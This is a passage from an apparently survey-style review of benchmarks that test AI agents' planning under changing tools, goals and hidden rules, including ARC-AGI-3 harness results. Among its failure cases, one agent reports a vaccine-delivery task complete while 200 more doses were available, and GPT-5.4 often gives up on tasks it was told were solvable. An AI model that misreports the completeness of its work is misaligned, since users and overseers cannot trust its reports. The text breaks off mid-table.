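| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.3% | 52.2% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 27.4% | 63.3% | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.2% | 41.1% | 27.3% |
| STT-Agent-4B | 21.5% | 64.4% | 27.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.7% | 10.0% | 10.6% |

With 227 tasks, the small gaps between the leading models could easily be due to chance. To measure the effect of the events, Hui and colleagues also ran four models on versions of the tasks without triggers. All four did better on these versions, and their ranking was different.

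Hui and colleagues trained STT-Agent-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, for this test, starting from Qwen3-4B. They collected 2,212 worked solutions to similar tasks and had a language model edit them to remove blind retries and add checks. They trained STT-Agent-4B on the edited solutions, then let it practise on further tasks. It scored 27.17%, about the same as the much larger GLM-5.1, which scored 27.31%.

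It tied because of the impossible tasks. On the solvable ones it scored almost four points below GLM-5.1. Recognising impossible tasks is useful but easy to overdo, and a program that declared every task impossible would score up to 13.2%, more than GPT-5.4 mini's 12.9%. The training tasks came from the same generator as the test, so the result doesn't show that the model would cope with other kinds of change. Still, its score on solvable tasks doubled, so the low scores of small models are partly due to a lack of practice.

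Hui and colleagues compared successful and failed runs and found three recurring errors. One is misreading the cause of a failure. For example, an agent was booking a trip from Shanghai to Paris via Amsterdam when a new transit rule made the passenger ineligible. The booking tool returned this reason, but the agent tried other ways of writing the passenger number, then blamed a temporary fault and tried again.

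Another error is stopping too early. One agent had to deliver 500 doses of vaccine, but its warehouse failed. It found 320 doses elsewhere, sent them, and reported the task complete, although a third warehouse had 200 more.

Hui and colleagues call the remaining error stale-state execution, which means acting on an outdated picture of the world. Their example is an agent that looked for an irrigation schedule, learned that none existed under that name, and guessed more than 20 other names. But nothing in their account suggests that a schedule had ever existed. The agent assumed without evidence that there was one and kept that assumption. This is a failure to handle hidden state, and it could have happened without any event.

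Restarting a task from the beginning has limited benefit. When Hui and colleagues gave models eight attempts at each task and counted the best one, the strongest model still solved fewer than half of the tasks.

*Evolving Agent Interfaces* (2026) uses OSWorld V2, a similar test on real software. It has 108 long workflows in desktop and web applications, and agents have to adapt to changes along the way.

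### Tools that are missing or broken

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools but didn't show them a list of the tools. The agent has to describe what it needs, and a search function returns up to 30 candidate tools. Each tool uses information the agent already has, such as an order number, to get new information, such as a refund status. Every task needs a chain of at least five calls. Only 185 of the tools are reliable originals, and each of these has five unreliable variants whose descriptions state the fault.

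In the harder version, the software replaces some of the necessary tools with substitutes. Some substitutes return an error message, some return a wrong value without signaling an error, such as "tuna" as the status of a refund, and others do a similar but different job. At least one route to the answer always remains.

Without replacements, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.1% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 51.9%. GPT-5.4's success rate fell to around 30% when only one route remained, and to 11.4% when that route was the longest. The 11.4% reflects both the loss of other routes and the length of the remaining one, since models also did worse on longer chains when every necessary tool worked.

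The software chooses the broken tools before the task begins, and they stay broken. In the terms of the tiger problem, the agent faces an unknown but fixed rule. It still has to replan, because it discovers the fault only after making a plan that uses the tool.

Silent failures did the most harm, as one would expect from Ye's experiments with failing office tools. When a tool returned a wrong value, agents used it as input for a later call in 42.2% of cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 55.9%. Agents never used an error message this way. Real silent failures may do even more harm, because an out-of-date refund status looks just like a correct one, while a careful reader would notice that "tuna" can't be a refund status.

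Liu and colleagues trace most failures to drift, in which an agent makes some progress, then makes an unhelpful call and gets no further. Drift accounted for 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures when no tools had been replaced. This definition is broad, since failed runs often end with unhelpful calls whatever the cause. It is more informative that the agent had already found a tool that would have helped before 78.0% of the unhelpful calls in failed runs. In those cases, it had searched well enough but chosen badly from the results.

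Models also fail in different ways. With broken tools, GPT-5.4 ended 80.6% of its failures by reporting that it couldn't find the answer, despite instructions that every task was solvable. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave a wrong answer in 65.9% of its failures, and Gemini 3.5 Flash searched without result in 85.1%. A user can respond to a report that no answer was found but may not notice a wrong answer.

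Giving agents more time helped little. Liu and colleagues prompted the agent to keep exploring whenever it was about to finish with a wrong answer. Most models gained less than five percentage points, even though they could infer from the prompt that their answer was wrong.

### Costs and constraints that come out late

PlanBench-XL accepts any working route, while *CostBench* (2025) also tests whether the agent finds the cheapest one. It offers several equivalent ways to complete a task at different costs, then blocks some of them while the agent is working. After a block, an agent that takes the first alternative it finds may complete the task but still plan badly, because it should have compared the costs of the remaining options again.

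*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle constraints that they learn about only by breaking them. Its 307 household tasks include getting the wrinkles out of a suit. The agent might suggest ironing it and learn that there is no iron at home, then suggest a hair dryer and learn that the user worries about tools that produce a lot of heat. The task ends when a plan breaks no constraint, the agent stops making progress, or it runs out of turns. Tasks at the middle level of difficulty have about 41 hidden constraints on average. The constraints never change, so this too is a test of hidden information.

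A plan must also pass review by three language models, which rate whether it is feasible, physically plausible, effective and safe. The table lists the two requirements separately.

| | Plan met all constraints | Plan also passed the judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.6% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 85.3% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.2% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.0% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.2% | 34.5% |
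| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.7% | 29.3% |

The left-hand column is closer to a measure of adaptive planning than the right-hand one, which Liu and colleagues present as that measure. Gemini 3.1 Pro adapted its plans to the constraints slightly more often than GPT-5 did, and lost most of its points because the judges didn't think its plans would work.

How the constraints were made probably explains part of this. Liu and colleagues had language models propose plans for each task, then turned the tools in those plans into constraints. This rules out most of the obvious solutions and leaves awkward ones, which judges are likely to mark down. The models did make some memory errors. About once every two tasks, on average across all ten models, they broke a preference the user had already stated.

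### Customers who change their minds

Sometimes the goal changes while the world stays the same. In the POMDP, this is a change in the reward R, with T and O unchanged. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tests such changes with 315 customer-service tasks in banking, retail and air travel. A language model plays the customer and follows a list of goals. In one task, the customer asks the agent to unlock a bank card and, once that is under way, wants to dispute a charge. The customer usually says that the subject has changed, so the benchmark mostly tests how agents handle announced changes.

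The models date from 2024 and 2025. On the new airline tasks, they did as follows.

| | Recovered from the change | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.2% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.2% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.6% | 40.0% |

An agent counts as having recovered if it acknowledged the new goal and didn't pass the customer to a human, even if it didn't achieve the goal. This is how GPT-4o could recover more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and still score lower.

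Rana and colleagues compare these scores with those on an older set of airline tasks, where GPT-4o scored 64.8% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 60.4%. One model did worse on the new tasks and the other did better. Because the two sets contain different tasks, neither difference measures how much a change of goal lowers a model's score.

The most serious error they describe is noticing the change late, which was Gemini 2.5 Flash's main problem. They also found that 89.1% of GPT-4o's tool calls in retail were redundant by their measure. However, the measure counts both exact repeats and any call after the second to the same function, so an agent that looks up four different orders for one customer can seem wasteful. *DynaRev* (2026) examines the same problem for web-browsing agents.

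### How often real tools change

Many current agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to software. An MCP server is a program that offers an agent a set of tools with descriptions of what they do. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked servers from 1,869 online repositories weekly for three months, and the share that responded properly fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. They also traced the published versions of 515 servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%.

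An agent that relies on its memory of how a tool worked a few months ago will often be wrong. Outdated knowledge differs from a mid-task change because the agent can read the current tool descriptions before it starts.

To test the effect, Liu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 rewrite the code of 123 servers in the ways real developers do, such as adding a tool, changing a parameter or rewording a description. Twelve models then attempted 201 tasks with the original servers and with the versions produced after three and five rounds of changes. A language model graded the results from 1 to 10.

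| | Original | Three rounds | Five rounds | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | 14.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.38 | 3.21 | 3.41 | None |

Planning and reasoning errors each rose by about 35% in the three strongest models, while formatting errors in tool calls hardly increased. One task was to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. In the original version, the agent searched for tickets between the two cities and got every train. In the changed version, the ticket tool's description mentioned that another tool provided station codes. The agent looked up the codes, searched between just two stations, and missed the other trains, although searching by city would still have worked.

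Adding a tool lowered scores the most, by 0.96 points, while removing one lowered them by only 0.13. Papadimitriou and Peng's result on added actions might suggest the opposite, but a language model has to read about a new tool even when it doesn't need it, and may use it when it shouldn't.

It is less clear that these results measure adaptation. The agent begins each task without having used the earlier version, so any routine the change could disrupt would have to come from training. Scores may have fallen only because the altered servers suit the tasks less well. Liu and colleagues' check on real servers suggests this. GPT-5.4 scored 12.3% lower on historical versions than on current ones, and simulated updates had also lowered scores. Both results make sense if the tasks fit the versions for which Liu and colleagues wrote them.

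### A web store that gains and loses features

Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Stay Still*, built a simulated online store and a program that changes it. They produced 50 different histories in which the store first gains features, then gains shortcuts that combine several steps, and finally loses some of its tools. They tested five models on one of these histories, with 15 tasks for each version of the store and four runs of each task. The score is the share of the customer's successive requests that the agent satisfied.

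| | Original | New features | Shortcuts | Tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56% | 65% | 77% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 46% | 62% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53% | 52% | 49% | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | 59% | 63% | 46% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 57% | 54% | 45% |

All five models did worse after the removal, GPT-5 by 32 percentage points and DeepSeek-V3.2 by only 3. But each version of the store has its own set of 15 tasks, so a few difficult tasks could produce drops of this size. Running the same tasks on two versions, where both allow it, would show whether the removal caused the drops.

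Li and colleagues also tested whether seeing records of earlier conversations helps agents. Raw records raised two models' average scores over the whole history and lowered those of the other three. After the removal, four of the five models did worse with records than without.

Outdated records can explain only part of the loss, because the agents' memory held only the last five conversations. From the sixth task in each version, everything they could remember came from the current store. The rest of the loss may have come from the longer prompt or from irrelevant cases distracting the agents.

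### Remembering what used to be true

*EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) arranges tasks in chains of successive versions. One part covers command-line work, another programming in a growing codebase, and a third a user whose preferences shift over many conversations. In one command-line chain, the agent always has to publish a web page on port 8080, but the deployment method, folder, permissions and branch rules change from version to version. Nothing changes while the agent is working on a version.

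Agents averaged 39.6% across the three parts. Xu and colleagues also count how often an agent solves every version in a chain, which is much harder because an agent that fails one version gets no credit for the chain.

They attribute part of the difficulty to memory systems that keep only the latest state. For example, when a company tightens a permission rule, the agent may overwrite its note of the old one. If it later has to work on an older release where the old rule still applies, it has no record of what that rule was or why it changed.

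Their remedy, EvoMem, keeps a version history of the agent's memory. Each time the agent changes a memory, the system saves the old text, the new text, the reason for the change and the evidence. The agent normally consults the current memory, but checks the history when a question concerns an earlier version or pieces of evidence conflict.

EvoMem improved results by an average of only 1.5% for single tasks and 3.7% for whole chains. It improved them more, by 6.1%, on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks that stay the same. EvoMem is therefore probably useful for keeping good records in general, and not especially for handling change.

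Menus and commands in desktop programs also differ between releases. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) introduces a test that runs the same kind of task on different releases of six applications, including office software and 3D design programs.

### How large the drop is

The tests use different tasks and scales, so comparing a score of 35% in one with 68% in another doesn't show which kind of change is harder. It is more informative to compare scores with and without the change in the same test. The table lists the drop in score wherever both figures are available.

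| Test and change | Model | Relative fall | Same tasks before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanBench-XL, one route left | GPT-5.4 | About 42% | Yes |
| PlanBench-XL, longest route left | GPT-5.4 | 78% | Yes |
| MCPEvol-Bench, five rounds | GPT-5.4 | 14% | Yes |
| MCPEvol-Bench, five rounds | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5% | Yes |
| Web store, tools removed | GPT-5 | 41% | No |
| Web store, tools removed | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6% | No |

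GPT-5.4 lost 14% in one test and 78% in another, so the loss depends heavily on how much the designers broke. Comparing two models in the same test avoids this problem. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 started almost level in MCPEvol-Bench, but Opus lost much less. It also lost less on the real historical servers, 4.1% against 12.3%, so the difference is less likely to be chance.

A fall in performance also doesn't show whether the agent missed the change or couldn't find a way around it. PlanBench-XL comes closest to separating the two, as Singh and colleagues did, because some faults produce an error message while others return a wrong value with no warning. Agents did better when they got an error message but still had trouble, so noticing the fault was only part of the problem.

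The published results cover models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and don't include GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Simulated users, generated tasks and automatic grading

Language models wrote most of these tasks, and often played the user and marked the results as well.

| Test | Wrote the tasks | Played the user | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| STT-Arena | Qwen3.5-397B | Qwen3.5-397B | Generated checks, and Qwen3.5-397B for impossible tasks |
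| PlanBench-XL | GPT-5.2 | No user | Comparison with a known answer |
| AdaPlanBench | Several models, from an existing collection | A model | Three models |
| AgentChangeBench | People and a model | A model | Partly GPT-4o mini |
| MCPEvol-Bench | DeepSeek-Chat | No user | DeepSeek-Chat |
| Web store | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Checks by the simulated customer |

There is little sign here that models have an advantage on tests they built themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average of the five models in the store it had built, and Qwen3.5-397B scored 28.8% on its own tasks, behind several other models.

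Mistakes in the tasks are a more serious concern. Hui and colleagues publish an example in which an agent has to deliver insulin to a clinic before 8:00 and is disrupted by the clinic closing early. The clinic closes at 12:00 in the task's plan but at 10:00 in the simulated user's script, and neither time should affect a delivery due before 8:00. Three people reviewed the finished tasks and may have removed this one. But if a few like it remain, even a perfect agent would fail some of them, and nobody has published a human score that would show how many.

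Simulated users can make a test too easy. The user in AdaPlanBench tells the agent which constraints its plan has broken, and the customers in AgentChangeBench often say outright that they want something else. Real customers may only hint at what they want, contradict themselves or forget to mention what matters. Rana and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet test goals that shift without an explicit signal.

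Automatic grading is most reliable when an ordinary program can check whether the agent reached the goal. In the command-line part of EvoArena, test scripts decide whether the agent has succeeded, and Xu and colleagues ran a reference solution for each version to confirm that it could pass. Household plans can't be checked this way. Human annotators broadly agreed with AdaPlanBench's judges, but neither the annotators nor the judges carried out the plans to see whether they worked.

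## Unfamiliar games whose rules must be discovered

In ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small computer games, the agent has to work out both the rules and the goal by playing. The best score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 100% in November. Newer models account for part of this rise, and better harnesses account for another large part.

### The games

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games made by the ARC Prize Foundation. At each turn the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. It can press one of up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell, though a game may offer only some of these. The effect of each key varies from game to game. Nothing moves until the agent acts, so quick reactions don't help.

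The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so players have to rely on basic ideas about objects, space and movement. Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones require players to combine what they learned earlier. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), which used a preview version with six games, notes that each further level introduced new mechanics.

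To make sure people could solve the games, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games. It kept a game only if at least two of about ten people completed it on their first attempt. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which is true of people as a group but not of each person. According to figures in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games were successful. All ten people who played r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35.

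### How the score works

The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a actions, ARC Prize computes

level score = (h ÷ a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level on their first try. If the baseline is 20, an agent that takes 20 actions scores 100%, one that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 4%. Official tests limit the agent to five times the baseline, which is 100 actions in this example. Reasoning and calculations don't count as actions, so an agent can think or run programs for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

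Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21. An agent that matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and gets stuck on the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 21, or 33%. The total score is the average over all games.

An agent can therefore score 50% by completing every level with 41% more actions than the baseline, or by playing some games perfectly and failing the others. An agent gets the maximum score for a level by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and the surplus can make up for slower levels in the same game. To score 100% overall, an agent must complete every level, but it doesn't have to beat the baseline on each.

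It is also a much higher standard than an average person reaches. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from records of play that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### Hidden rules and hidden state

In terms of the tiger problem, ARC-AGI-3 mostly tests how agents handle rules that are unknown but fixed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the games' mechanics as deterministic, meaning the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

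Some of the state is hidden too, but ARC Prize doesn't say how much. The agent sees the whole frame, unlike the robot in the gridworld of Sandfuchs and colleagues, which had to uncover its map 25 cells at a time. But ARC Prize's automated checks identify a situation by its frame and a "hidden state", so a game can store facts that the frame doesn't show. ARC Prize also calls imperfect information a natural feature of many environments. In at least one level, players couldn't know the best route at the start, and after an early wrong choice they could no longer finish in the fewest possible actions.

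The published descriptions mention new mechanics only between levels, and the agent gets notice of these because the game reports the level with each frame. *ARC-AGI-3* doesn't say whether a rule ever changes during a level. Any such change would have to result from the agent's own moves, since the games are deterministic and nothing happens between turns. For example, a key that stops working after 20 moves would follow a fixed rule with a hidden counter, and an agent could discover that rule by restarting the level and counting. ARC-AGI-3 therefore contains nothing quite like the sensor that breaks without notice.

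### From 0.5% to 100%

ARC Prize keeps 110 of the 135 games out of public view. It tests commercial models on 55 of them, the semi-private set, and uses the other 55 for a competition. The scores below come from the semi-private set.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Official, no tools |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Official |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Official |
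| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not stated |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not stated |

The November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per release and doesn't name the harness. It gives GPT-6 a score of 99.95%, which fits Astra's best result with the Provider Adapter and is far above any of the model's scores in the Standard harness. The November scores therefore probably come from setups similar to the Provider Adapter. If so, they aren't comparable with the March and July scores.

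Early models learned things about the games but failed to combine them. In spring 2026, ARC Prize studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.18%, for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Rodionov (2026) summarises the findings in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*. The models sometimes saw what an action did nearby without working out the general rule, or treated a new game like a familiar one. They also completed early levels without learning anything they could use in later ones.

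When Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, ARC Prize attributed its lead to stronger logical reasoning, according to the news site The Decoder. The model solved five games that no earlier model had solved, four of them at least as efficiently as humans.

Practice on similar games may also have contributed. The foundation believes this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which consist of static puzzles. It points out that Gemini 3 used the puzzles' correct colour code in its reasoning although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made the private games differ from the public ones so that such practice would be harder to benefit from. But an AI company could still generate thousands of grid games without instructions and train a model on them, and nobody could tell this from a high score.

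### The same model in two harnesses

In September, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the same games in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for long tasks. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses conversations that grow too long, a step called compaction. The table gives the score and total cost at each level of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before answering.

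| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

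At maximum effort, changing the harness raised the same model's score by 36 points and cut the cost by a third. This suggests that agents with the Standard harness usually failed because they lost track of what they had already worked out, not because the game was too hard for the model.

Effort mattered a great deal in the Standard harness and very little in the Provider Adapter. A plausible reason is that an agent that forgets its reasoning has to make sense of the game again at every move, while one that remembers it only has to think about what is new.

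In the bottom row, effort was set to "none", so there should be little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the Provider Adapter still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Much of that gain must come from something else, most likely from keeping more of the conversation. Oddly, the model also did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low reasoning. Perhaps a model that can't reason in private does more of its work in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

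OpenAI had found a similar effect in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.78%. The company was puzzled because the same model had finished Pokémon FireRed. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the short notes it had written with them, but not the plans behind those moves. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, so the agent gradually lost its early observations.

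OpenAI then ran the 25 public games again, retaining the model's reasoning and using compaction instead of deletion. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI doesn't report separate scores for the two changes, so the study doesn't show how much each contributed.

OpenAI's 38.3% and Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, which headlines compared, were scored on different games. OpenAI's figure comes from the public set, which is easier. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.78% on the semi-private set.

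The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet, responding for ARC Prize, considers harnesses built for the benchmark off limits but general settings that every customer can use fair. He accepted that companies may therefore use different settings, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". Part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If so, some of Claude Opus 5's lead in July came from the interface.

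ARC Prize now publishes results for both harnesses. It argues that the Standard harness allows fair comparisons because it gives every model the same interface, and that a truly general AI should be able to manage with it. Both arguments are reasonable, but the Provider Adapter is a better guide to how well agents plan in practice, since OpenAI uses the same features in its products. It is also closer to the human tests, because people remember why they made their last move.

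Other tests may underrate models for the same reason. The harness in *LLM-WikiRace* also discards the model's reasoning after every click, and nobody has published results for that game with the reasoning kept.

### What GPT-6 Astra did with its memory

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people to explore a game, even one they eventually solved. It now describes the results as closer to all or nothing, because a leading model that understands a game's mechanics usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

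Astra's notes in the Standard harness partly show how it kept track of a game. In one game it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", recording the turn and the player's position, load and direction. In another it listed the lengths of several coloured mechanisms and the order in which to extend or shorten them. These notes largely serve the purpose of a belief, since in a deterministic game the agent needs no probabilities for a fact it has established.

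ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a research harness that lets the model run code. In tu93, a maze game with guards and moving patrols, the model started with a program that found routes. It then added programs for combat and for the patrols' movements, and another that compared its predictions with what the game showed.

The semi-private run at maximum effort cost about $315 per game with the Provider Adapter and $475 with the Standard harness. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

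### Harnesses for the public games

Scores on the public games are less reliable evidence because anyone building a harness can study those games first. To make this point, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on them by repeating recorded human moves. It had also hired researchers to build harnesses with access to only three of the public games, and then tested the harnesses on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but the score on bp35 was 0% with or without it.

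By summer 2026, several teams had solved almost the whole public set with models that scored far lower in the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol has the most complete series of results.

| Harness, all with GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public set |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| Reasoning retained, with compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |
| Rodionov's coding agent with replay checks | About 99% |

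Hacker News commenter westurner quotes an announcement in which Schema's developers report 99% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. The harnesses in the table differ in many ways, so their scores don't show which feature mattered.

Rodionov tested four versions of one coding agent, all of which could store files and run programs. One had to keep a written description of how the game worked. Another also had to write the rules as a program that predicts what each action will do. A third had to simplify that program at regular intervals, for example by replacing several special cases with a common rule.

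The fourth version also had to check its program against the game so far. If the agent has made 30 moves, it runs the same 30 moves through its program and compares every predicted frame with the recorded one. This uses no actions in the game. A mismatch proves that the program is wrong, but even if every frame matches, the program may still be wrong about situations the agent hasn't met.

Rodionov ran each version once on every public game with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at two levels of effort. The version with replay checks came first every time, though sometimes narrowly, and it used far more computing power. Writing the rules as a program didn't always help. With GPT-5.5, the agent that only had to keep a written description did better than the one that also had to maintain a program. The model and effort level often mattered more than the version.

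With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, even the version with a written description completed every public level, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. This version could still write short programs at any time, so the result suggests that a strong model doesn't need instructions on when to use code, not that code is useless. However, GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than the games, and Rodionov cautions that the results apply only to the public set.

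NVIDIA reached a similar result with Agentic Variation Operators (AVO), a general coding agent that engineers had used to speed up programs for graphics chips. AVO keeps a lasting record of earlier attempts and their results, and a supervisor steps in when the main agent stops making progress or repeats itself. With Claude Opus 5, AVO completed all 183 levels of the public set in 6,624 actions and scored 100.00. Another harness, VISTA, needed 7,542 actions with the same model.

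In its headline, NVIDIA compares this 100% with the model's 30% on ARC Prize's leaderboard. The company warns against attributing the gap to AVO, because the reasoning setting and the rest of the setup differed. The games were also different, since the 30% comes from the semi-private set.

A supervisor like AVO's might break the loops that leading models got stuck in during the Wikipedia game, but NVIDIA hasn't run AVO without one, so the supervisor's effect is unknown.

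Memory also affects the cost. Strands Agents, the developers of another harness, cite a finding from the PRO-LONG research that storing the history outside the conversation and retrieving only the relevant parts used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) than Schema and another specialised harness. The scores were similar.

GPT-6 Astra's result on the semi-private set shows that a model with general-purpose settings can do almost perfectly on games that no harness builder has seen, which removes one doubt about these public-set scores. But outsiders can't examine in detail how it did so, because ARC Prize publishes results for individual games only from the public set, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* points out.

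### Smaller models

Most smaller models remain far behind. In October 2026, ARC Prize listed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81%, Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82% and Meta's Muse Spark Open at 0.42%. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% in November. Gemini 3.8 Flash did much better, with 35.00%.

The same models often do well when they don't have to gather evidence themselves. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, where each puzzle comes with worked examples of the rule. This resembles the contrast between card sorting and AdaExploreBench. But the harness may again explain part of the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar gap, scoring 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, and changing two settings closed much of it on the public set. It is hard to say how much of the small models' deficit comes from the models themselves until somebody runs them with their reasoning retained.

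Small models also matter in the foundation's annual competition, where entries play the fully private games without internet access and so can't call a commercial model. ARC Prize (2026) awarded the first interim prizes for entries submitted by June 30. The winner, Tufa Labs, had a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model write and run Python code as it played. The next two entries gave a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model pictures of the board and prompted it for a short plan and its next actions.

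Extra components did little to help these entries. Tufa Labs found that hand-designed tools made its model perform worse. The third entry could generate several candidate actions and choose among them, but its best run had this feature switched off. Its developer also found that results on the public games predicted the official ranking poorly.

### Learning over several attempts

ARC-AGI-3 measures how an agent does on its first encounter with a game. In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested how much agents improve when they replay a game. They wrote 20 text games with rules that go against common sense. In one, the player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch rather than by working hard. The agent knows its goal and the available actions, but not the rules. It plays each game five times, or ten if the game is particularly hard, and may use what it remembers from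 earlier attempts.

Between 21 and 30 college students also played each game. The table gives the average over all games, on a scale Li and colleagues adjusted to make the games comparable. The second name in each row is the harness.

| | Best attempt | Average attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 |
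| Claude Opus 5, OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 74.3 | 54.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenCode | 57.0 | 41.1 |
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Five best students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 |

Li and colleagues correctly conclude that the best people still score higher than the agents, but the lead is narrow and the comparison favours people. The top human score is the best result among more than 20 students, chosen separately for each game, while an agent's score is an average over three runs. The five best students in each game, about a fifth of the players, averaged less than Claude Opus 5.5. When average attempts are compared, the leading agents were ahead of even the best student.

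The best students also varied their strategies more than agents did, and followed a setback with a personal best 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. But Li and colleagues had selected these students for their high best scores, so the students' higher rate of personal bests isn't surprising.

In one game, Claude Opus 5 planned badly even though it knew the rules. It correctly stated which rooms of a haunted inn were unsafe for which guests, but gave each guest the first suitable room and had no safe room left for a later guest. On the next attempt, it kept rooms free for the guests who had fewer options.

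In another game, which involves combining ingredients to make gems, one combination failed and the agent recorded a rule in its memory system against many others, including one that would have worked. Keeping the full record of past attempts avoids this, and with Kimi K3 it worked better than the more elaborate memory systems. With Claude Opus 5, two systems that distil lessons from past attempts did slightly better than the full record. Both models did better still in OpenCode, where they could decide when to look back at past attempts.

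### When only the surface changes

In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change between attempts while the rules stay the same. Li and colleagues compared these with versions in which nothing changes, and measured how many points agents gained per attempt.

| OpenCode harness | Nothing changes | Surface changes |
|---|---|---|
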